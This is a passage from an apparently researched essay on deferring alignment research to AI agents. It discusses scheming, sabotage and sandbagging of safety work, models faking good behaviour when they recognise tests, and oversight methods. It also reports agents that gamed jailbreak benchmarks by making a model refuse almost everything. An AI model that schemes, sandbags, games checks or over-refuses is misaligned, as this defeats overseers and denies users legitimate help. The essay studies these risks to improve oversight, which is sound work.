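|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 20% | 41% |

More "safe" results from studies of the same kind would make matters worse. If the theory starts with a 20% chance of being false, twenty "safe" results out of twenty put the chance of scheming at 49%. A safe agent should fail about one study in five, so an unbroken run of "safe" results suggests that the studies would have come out "safe" whether or not the agent was scheming. The first ten raise the probability that the theory is false from 20% to 82%. Eight "safe" results and two "unsafe" ones would be more reassuring, because a false theory would have produced ten "safe" results. The chance of scheming would then be about 3%.

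If people know that the studies share a theory, they can test that theory separately, which is far more useful than running an eleventh study. But Bowkis and colleagues expect some connections between studies to be unknown. A group of studies can be connected in a way that doesn't show up when comparing any two of them. Connections can also appear suddenly, for instance if a new agent gains an ability that many earlier studies assumed no agent would have.

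Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map which pieces of evidence depend on which. Another option is to base the assessment on a few decisive studies, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its judgement about which studies matter.

### Checking the work and checking the worker

Carlsmith describes two ways to evaluate research, output-focused and process-focused. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine its claims (output-focused) or find out about the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it (process-focused). Most people do some of each. Carlsmith gives the example of a police investigator who believes a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi, partly because the suspect probably couldn't have made up so much detail. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would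 be much weaker evidence.

A scientist who reviews a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, so the review only has to catch honest mistakes. People know much less about what an AI agent was trying to do, so an equally careful review of its work gives them less assurance.

Nobody knows how well safety researchers would spot flaws in alignment research done by AI. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests giving them flawed AI output without warning and seeing whether they notice. If they missed fairly simple flaws, they would be unlikely to find subtle ones. It concedes that the experiment mostly doesn't work as it stands, though a similar one might. The evaluation of interpretability studies gives a partial answer. The experts and the AI evaluator each found failures that the other missed, so people and AI together find more than either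 alone, but nobody knows how many failures both missed.

### Can AI help people to judge?

Scalable oversight uses AI to improve human checking. People can split a hard question into easier ones, listen to two AIs argue opposite sides, or write down their standards and have an AI apply them. They can also use a lot of computing power on one evaluation, then train a system that needs less to imitate the result.

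How far these methods can go is an open question. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could judge new work in string theory, no matter how many debates they heard. But an alignment MVP only has to match the best human researchers, and those researchers can be the judges. The gap in ability between the judges and the AI would then be much smaller than the gap between people and a superintelligence.

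Bowkis and colleagues raise two difficulties that remain even with expert judges. The first is that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, such as how much researchers can learn about the next agent from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. The second is that splitting a question helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody has shown this for the hardest tasks in alignment research.

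The other difficulty is combining the answers. A debate breaks a claim into the steps of an argument, and the conclusion holds if every step does. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and most scalable oversight methods have no good way to handle dependence between them. In the example above, judges could check all ten studies, find nothing wrong, and still underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about 400.

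One remedy would be to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People would have less to read and fewer connections to trace. But if the original conclusions shared a mistake, the first agent would still score well by preserving it.

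### Does good work on easy questions carry over?

Developers can also train an AI on work they can grade and hope that it does equally well on work they can't. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) defends a version of this against an objection that Clymer sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". According to this objection, people want AI's help because they don't know how to make a powerful AI safe, so if they reward the answers they agree with, the AI will repeat their mistakes more persuasively.

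Clymer proposes grading agents on how they reach their conclusions. Graders would reward agents for changing their minds sensibly in response to evidence and for identifying the important uncertainties. The graders would use questions they had no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment. Developers could test the method by leaving everything after 2020 out of the training data and checking whether the agents could forecast later events or rediscover later findings. They would then ask a panel of agents with slightly different training about important questions, such as whether to release a new model.

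He thinks the agents only need to reach better conclusions than people would without them, so they don't have to be unbiased or always right. They do have to start out mostly earnest and stay that way as the work gets harder. He expects them to stay earnest partly by watching one another for signs of change.

Commenters were unconvinced. One said that the dangerous mistakes are the subtle ones, and that finding and fixing an AI's errors in mathematics or code seemed to take longer than doing the work without AI. Another objection was that an AI may be neither earnest nor scheming but have unsettled goals that depend on its surroundings, and that a group of such AIs would not necessarily steer one another back towards what people wanted. Clymer answered that human groups are also messy and tend to improve over time. The reply was that most groups of people asked to solve alignment would at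 some point decide to do something else.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of Clymer's case. Agents could be right more often than people and still make mistakes that are harder to catch. Slight differences in training would not make the panel's members independent of each other, because they would still share most of their training data.

Bowkis and colleagues see a more basic problem, which is that nobody can measure how well a skill carries over to tasks that nobody can judge. Suppose developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't score the designs, so they train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the AI will only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

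Carlsmith suggests estimating how well an AI's training will carry over to problems people can't check by first testing it on problems they can. For example, if people can mark physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. A good result is some evidence that it will do well on level 3, provided that the step from level 2 to 3 resembles the step from level 1 to 2. Larger steps may not resemble the ones people can test. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research institute, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for its employees.

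### Starting with the work that is easiest to check

Carlsmith proposes that people first automate empirical alignment research, where experiments can settle many of the questions. AI systems would then run large numbers of experiments on methods for checking research. For example, they could test which kinds of debate lead an uninformed judge to the truth, or what a model's internal activity reveals about its aims. People would then use the improved methods to judge conceptual research.

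The experiments need questions with known answers, which are scarce in conceptual fields. Carlsmith suggests testing debate on narrow points, such as whether a particular objection is strong, because philosophers who disagree about the big questions often agree on these. He also suggests testing AIs' forecasts of events that happened after their training data ends, or building a simulated society, having AIs predict what will happen in it, and then running the simulation to check.

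He takes some comfort from commercial incentives. Companies also want AI to design products, plan strategy and look for cancer treatments, and they can't easily check that work either, so they will put effort into better methods. But the methods may arrive too late, or only with systems that are more likely to scheme.

So far, there is evidence only for the first stage of the plan. In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks so that they would not need a fallible human judge to decide whether a fix worked. They did this partly because of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues. Nobody has yet shown that a large amount of automated experimental work makes people better at judging conceptual research. Anthropic's slow progress on supervising fuzzy tasks in 2025 is discouraging, though its researchers had far less automated help then.

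Cotton-Barratt points to another risk of automating the measurable work first. People may understand how to train an aligned system better than they can measure whether it is aligned. A company that let AI agents optimise its best measure of alignment might then end up with a worse system than if it had followed its own best guess about training.

Carlsmith's order also leaves one piece of conceptual work that people can't put off. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances. But he accepts that a safety case for one is at least partly a conceptual project, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. People would have to make that estimate for the first automated conceptual researchers before those researchers could help improve such estimates. They may well succeed, because the first such systems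 should be weak enough for other safeguards to work. However, Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to fail at this task.

### Sabotage has to be ruled out first

Most of these remedies assume that the AI isn't scheming. A scheming AI could deliberately do poor alignment research or hold back its best work while doing excellent work in other fields, so success in automating biology would be no reason for confidence about alignment. Tests of how behaviour carries over to work people can't check would also lose their value, since the AI could choose to behave well only when people can check.

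Carlsmith sees three ways around this. Scheming might not arise in the systems people want to use. If it does, people might detect or prevent it. Or they might get good research out of a scheming AI. He finds this last option quite scary, and it would probably require very strong checks on the research itself. It is hardly available for deferred problems with no reliable check, so people need good evidence that the AI isn't scheming before they give it those problems.

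### Conditions for deferring to AIs

Greenblatt describes what people would need before letting AIs do virtually all of the work of building their own successors, handling outside threats and deciding on strategy. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* assumes that people have little time, and he would much prefer that they had more. His conditions are roughly these:

1. The AIs are not scheming and do not seek power for themselves.
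2. They accept correction and shutdown from the people officially in charge.
3. They do good work on messy conceptual problems where nobody can check the result.
4. They weigh evidence well, notice safety problems early and make sensible strategic choices when feedback is poor.
5. People's tests of all this are not misleading. The AIs are not faking good behaviour or acting differently because they recognise a test, and nobody has tampered with their training.
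6. The AIs keep these qualities through the equivalent of a decade or more of human work, across thousands of copies or more.

Greenblatt's target is for AIs to do alignment research as well as top human experts. He thinks AIs with the judgement of any of several thoughtful researchers would be good enough to keep risk moderately low if people handled the rest well, even though those researchers disagree with one another a great deal. He therefore mostly rejects some people's claim that wide disagreement among experts about AI safety proves the necessary judgement is out of reach.

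He can accept an imperfect start because the AIs would work on improving their own alignment and judgement, and then those of their successors. He calls the range of starting points from which this succeeds the "Basin of Good Deference". It corresponds to the case in the ten-step chain above where the chance of a mistake keeps shrinking. He thinks AIs with a good start would have an over 90% chance of managing the risks, even if they were only about a month ahead of rival projects. But he admits that nobody knows how good the start has to be, and that a good enough one may be very hard to achieve.

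Evidence from late 2026 suggests that current models fail at least two of the conditions. They did poorly on METR's two tests of judgement, so they don't yet do good work where results are hard to check. The tests are also becoming less reliable, since Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more awareness of being evaluated.

Greenblatt also expects the testing to be difficult. People would have to draw conclusions about tasks they can't check, on a scale too large to try even once. He thinks they could learn enough to improve the AIs but not enough to be highly confident. With only a few months, the process would probably be "a huge mess", but a few years would make it much easier.

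When they defer, he thinks they should choose AIs only slightly above the minimum ability required. More capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, and AIs at the level of top experts might already work over 30 times as fast as people. He worries that companies will instead keep making their systems more capable and put off preparing to defer because deferring sounds more frightening. A team that postpones a stalled problem until AI improves faces the same trade-off, since better systems will also be harder to trust.

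People could defer to AIs gradually. Redwood Research's essay allows for trusting AIs completely with some tasks while people keep others, such as making strategic decisions until later AIs are good enough to take over. For the stalled problems, agents could search for proofs while people control the specifications and the overall safety assessment. Greenblatt doubts that such a division could last long, because human work could quickly become too slow to compete.

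## What has to be done before AI researchers can take over?

How much a team gets out of AI researchers depends partly on what the team already knows. If its members can't say exactly what they want, or can't tell a good result from a merely plausible one, much of the agents' work will be wasted. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes this with a multiplicative model, in which people become managers of AI systems that work like graduate students, and their skill at directing and judging research multiplies what the systems achieve. The additive model instead sums human and AI labour.

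### What preparation adds

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the two models differ. Suppose one unit is the research a small team does in a year, and 100 units of AI labour are available for the team's research direction during crunch time. If the team can use only a fifth of that labour, because the rest answers the wrong question or comes in a form nobody on the team can check, it gets 20 units.

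Now suppose the team had spent the three years before crunch time working on the direction, and this raised the usable share from 0.2 to 0.5. The team would get 50 units instead of 20, so the three years of work added 30. Under the additive model, that work added only the 3 units that the team completed itself.

The gain from better judgement is the rise in the usable share times the amount of AI labour. With 10 units of AI labour, the gain would be 3 units, no more than the team's own output, but with 1,000 it would be 300. In this model, preparation becomes more valuable the more AI labour people expect.

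Nobody has measured how much of the AI systems' work a team can use, though, and AI systems might raise that share without human preparation. If a better model arrived two months into crunch time and explained its work so clearly that an unprepared team could also use half of it, the three years of preparation would have helped only during those two months.

One reader of the post gave personal evidence for the multiplicative view. This reader got value from language models only on subjects they almost knew already. The models usually gave several convincing wrong answers first, and on those subjects the reader could see that they missed the point and quickly recognise a correct one. The reader suspected that some people have a negative multiplier, so that using a model leaves them worse off.

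*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a related, more formal model, in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Human judgement can be a bottleneck. If nobody can build on a result until a person has assessed it, doubling the number of agents achieves little. If agents can partly make up for weak judgement by running more experiments, preparation matters less.

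### Should people study the problem or the methods of oversight?

A commenter on the post accepted that people's ability to judge AI research might limit progress on a favourite problem, but expected work on scalable oversight and other safeguards to help more than studying the problem to become a better supervisor. The commenter argued that better safeguards would let people use more powerful models at the same risk, which would help with everyone's problems at once. In the commenter's view, a lack of expert supervisors would not hold research back for long compared with being unable to deploy the best AI safely.

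The illustrative numbers support this when there are many problems. Suppose better safeguards let people use 150 units of AI labour instead of 100 on each of ten problems, and the usable share stays at 0.2. This adds 10 usable units per problem, or 100 in total, compared with the 30 added by three years spent studying one problem.

The post's author replied that "the same risk" has no clear meaning, since experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 99% to 0.0001%. Better estimates would need the kind of basic research that the commenter ranked second. The commenter thought experts would disagree far less about a particular model in a particular use after extensive testing. A company could also ask whether its safety team was equally worried by two plans. That is practical, but a team can be equally worried about both plans and wrong about one, especially if the evidence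 for both depends on the same mistaken theory.

Safeguards also don't spare people from having to recognise a good answer, which is the hard part of a problem like defining harm.

The August 2026 trial seems to count against both kinds of preparation, because agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But people had given both groups their measures. Anthropic's follow-up experiment showed how much those measures mattered. Three teams of eight agents tried to make a small model resist jailbreaks, and each team saw its score on only one benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three other measures, the average change was close to zero.

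Some agents had raised their scores by making the model refuse almost everything. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for this reason had closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. So on problems that people can already measure, a good set of measures seemed to multiply the agents' output, while expert ideas did not. Before accepting each benchmark in the main trial, the researchers had read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses.

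### What a neglected direction loses

A research direction gets harder to restart when nobody works on it, because the things that agents would need break or never get made.

**Measures** go out of date as models improve. The August study used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9, since a higher score would have left little room for improvement. A benchmark that suits today's models may be useless by the time AI agents are ready to take over the research, unless somebody keeps replacing the easy questions.

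Many measures are also poor to begin with. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai and Ho, 2026) applied a principle from the social sciences, that two measures of the same thing should agree. It compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly, and some agreed better with benchmarks that were similar only in format. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. An agent could raise a model's BBQ accuracy by making it better at reasoning, and the people overseeing the agent might think the model had become fairer.

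Much of the **training data** is a by-product of people doing the research, so it disappears when they stop. A team that tries six definitions of deception and rejects five has learned why each one fails, but it may publish only the sixth. Once its members move to other work, they forget why they rejected the others. Future AI systems can guess at those reasons but can't recover them.

Published work matters too, because a direction with few papers gives agents much less to start from. In the August study, 98% of the methods that agents tried against sycophancy followed one approach from 2023, and 95% of those against power seeking belonged to one family of established training methods. Without internet access, agents working on sycophancy closed 29% of the gap when they had a survey of earlier research and 21% when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied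 by more than that difference, so this is only weak evidence that the survey helped.

**Benchmarks for conceptual research** barely exist, and making them takes expert time that AI can't easily replace. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects, each rated by hand. The researchers reasoned that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good.

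One of their examples is an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, and a critique that pointed this out scored between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength.

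A short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so the 1,458 ratings took at least 120 hours, and probably several times that, because many of the texts are longer. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques herself. A company can't hire a rater like her at short notice, and if she left, nobody else could extend the dataset to quite the same standard.

The dataset still has weaknesses. Long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising their style. More capable models generally scored higher, but extra reasoning usually didn't help, which resembles what Leike found on the fuzzy tasks he had answers for.

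**Software** stops working when the models it was written for go out of use. Interpretability code is especially vulnerable because it depends on the internals of a particular model. Africa recommends building research tools now so that experienced people can direct many agents. He reports that Anthropic found its remaining obstacles to automation were largely that agents had too few tools and too little context about the work, and that it could fix both fairly easily. If nobody is working on a direction, nobody would notice which tools or context were missing.

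**People able to review results** take the longest to replace. Researchers learn to judge work largely by doing it, so nobody new learns while a direction is dormant. When asked whether present safety research is therefore mostly a way to train researchers, the post's author said he hadn't meant that, but he thought training people and producing knowledge were both significant. Africa expects senior researchers with good judgement to become more valuable as agents make experiments cheaper. But agents are taking over the routine experiments that junior researchers used to learn from, so the shortage of reviewers could get worse even in directions that people haven't deferred.

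### Fifty years of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Predicting the shape from the chain was an open problem for more than 50 years, until DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold largely solved it. In a 2020 test, AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

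People spent decades unintentionally preparing for AlphaFold, even though protein structure prediction looks like a perfect case of a problem that waited for AI. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures, opened in 1971. By the time of AlphaFold, biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, each of which took months to years. At six months each, that would be 50,000 years of work. More than 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to the archive, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*.

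The field also had a trusted measure. In a competition called CASP, held every two years, teams predict protein structures that biologists have recently solved but not released, and assessors judge the predictions without knowing who made them. CASP began in 1994, and the 2020 test was its fourteenth. The competition works only because biologists agree to hold back new structures until each round ends, as *Protein Data Bank* explains.

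*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* concludes that the breakthrough would have been impossible without the archive and the competition. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the work behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "depended critically" on open access to the archive. They work for the archive, but AlphaFold was trained directly on its structures.

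The groundwork for AlphaFold didn't have to be complete. After decades of effort, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). DeepMind trained AlphaFold on experimental structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more, and then trained a new version on the experimental structures and the most confident predictions, which improved its accuracy. AI could extend the data, but it needed a reliable core to start from. AlphaFold also needed new ideas, since DeepMind had completely redesigned the system after the previous competition.

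Alignment researchers can't copy all of this, because no experiment reveals the correct definition of harm the way one can show a protein's shape. Biologists also had reasons unrelated to AI to determine each structure, so the archive grew without anyone planning for AlphaFold. A deferred alignment direction has no similar steady supply of data.

Researchers working on a direction could copy the blind test by routinely keeping a few new results private until they have tested each generation of agents on them, so that no agent could have memorised the answers. They could then publish the results. This would take little effort, but someone has to keep producing new results.

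### When waiting for a better AI is not an option

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues against the view that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for because a misaligned superintelligence would make all other problems irrelevant and an aligned one would solve them. The paper is mostly about those other problems, such as new weapons, concentrated power and the rights of digital minds. Alignment is the one problem that nobody can leave to an aligned superintelligence, because people would have to solve it before they had one. But many of the paper's arguments also apply to leaving alignment research to weaker AI systems.

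They agree that waiting sometimes makes sense. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today can make a difference only until then. They also give several reasons why other problems can't wait:

| Reason | Their example | Does it apply to alignment research? |
|---|---|---|
| The problem comes before capable help | People use AI to seize power before superintelligence could prevent it | Yes. People must judge the first AI researchers without help from trusted ones |
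| Early decisions set precedents | Rules on autonomous weapons | To rules for reviewing AI research more than to the research itself |
| Some preparation takes years | Negotiating treaties, training people | Yes, above all to training reviewers |
| Rivals will agree only while nobody knows who will win | The US and China promise to share power | To agreements on the pace of development, hardly to research |
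| Early work brings AI help sooner | Collecting data, writing precise questions | Yes |
| Early work affects who gets AI help | A few company leaders or the wider public | Yes, to researchers outside the companies |

Training people is hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a period of very fast progress to a world where technology advances at the usual pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If research went ten times as fast, a reviewer who needed three years of training would start work after the field had made as much progress as it used to make in thirty years. AI tutors might shorten the training, but probably not tenfold.

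They think that bringing AI help forward by even a few months could be enormously useful. If crunch time offered 100 units of AI labour over a year, starting three months earlier would add 25. Data and precise questions might bring that help forward for one research direction, even if the models arrived no sooner.

Access could be a serious problem for teams outside AI companies. OpenAI, for example, published its 722 mathematics manuscripts without releasing the model that wrote them. A university group that leaves interpretability to future AI may find that the AI is good enough but the group isn't allowed to use it.

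### What to work on now

One safety researcher would start by automating procedures that people have already designed, such as generating tests for bad behaviour, searching for prompts that break a model's safeguards and training monitors. Ideally, a safety team could plug each new model into these procedures on the day it was released. Any delay would waste available help and leave the next model less safe than it could have been. The researcher expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to make most of this preparation obsolete. The aim is only to stay a few months ahead, so that each model helps to make its successor safe.

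This researcher also suggests that people write detailed project proposals now instead of carrying out every project themselves, particularly where agents could later do many parts in parallel. The researcher also recommends looking for safety methods that improve predictably with more computing power, and asking what a company could usefully spend a billion dollars of computing on. Few current methods could make good use of that much.

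Cotton-Barratt, who would leave the automation of experiments to the companies, suggests four ways to make AI better at conceptual work:

- collecting training data
- building software that gets more research out of existing models
- learning more from the conceptual research that people have already done
- making benchmarks, or at least describing good ones for others to build

He calls this work "somewhat fraught", since better conceptual reasoning could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks it is probably worth doing. He is also interested in ways for an AI to help align itself, by judging whether each change in training would make it more like the system it wants to be. That could go badly if the AI didn't start out caring about alignment, and it would be hard to be sure that it did.

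A commenter on the multiplicative-model post listed three kinds of problems to work on before crunch time:

1. Problems that people must solve before they can safely and usefully speed up research with AI, such as scalable oversight.
2. Problems that AI won't speed up much, such as very conceptual questions and policy.
3. Problems that a few years of hard work could turn from difficult to easy to speed up. The commenter's example was the work of the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

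The third category seems most relevant to the stalled directions. It includes the graded measures agents need for interpretability research and the tools ARIA is building for formal specification.

These proposals conflict less than they seem to. Automated tests and monitors for current models belong in the commenter's first category, because people need them to use the first AI researchers safely. The proposals compete mainly for people, since those who could design a good measure of deception could often also lead a team building monitors. Africa would have agents do most of the building. He wants funders to stop paying for the capacity to carry out experiments and instead back researchers with good judgement, although he has low confidence in hiring many of them. Someone told his team that human judgement about research might be no better than AI's by the end of 2026. He thought that highly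 speculative, and there is no sign in METR's November tests of judgement that it has happened.

### Why some work should continue in every direction

All of these proposals depend on forecasts of what AI will be good at. Jenner distrusted his own forecasts, so he suggested a mix of research close to the one people would choose without AI help.

Other people's forecasting errors give him some support. Dalrymple underestimated AI progress while he was running ARIA's programme, and most of the people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed expected agents to struggle with the engineering, but the agents did it well.

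How much this should change a plan depends on how quickly the benefits of adding people shrink. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people can work on two directions before crunch time, and AI will then offer 100 units of labour on only one of them. If nobody has worked on a direction, the usable share of AI labour there is 0.05. Two people raise it to 0.25, eight to 0.46 and ten to 0.5.

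If all ten work on the direction that AI turns out to help with, they get 50 units, but if they work on the other one they get only 5. If eight work on the direction they think more likely and two on the other, they get 46 units if they are right and 25 if they are wrong. Putting everyone on one direction is better only if they are more than 83% sure that AI will help with that direction.

That result assumes that the first two people provide much of the benefit, which is plausible if their main task is to keep the measures, data and code usable and to know enough to judge new results. If each person added the same amount, the team should put everyone on the more likely direction. A very small group may also achieve nothing if its members leave or can't get access to good models.

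MacAskill and Moorhouse advise something similar even for problems they think can wait. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, but still want at least a few people to develop expertise in it.

The few who stay on a deferred direction should probably change the kind of research they do, rather than just do less of it. Jenner pointed out that experiments look quite different when they support conceptual work than when they are the main product. For example, a team hoping to explain a whole model by hand would try to cover as much of it as possible. Two people preparing for agents to do that would do better to explain a few difficult parts very carefully, and use them to find out where their definition of a good explanation fails.
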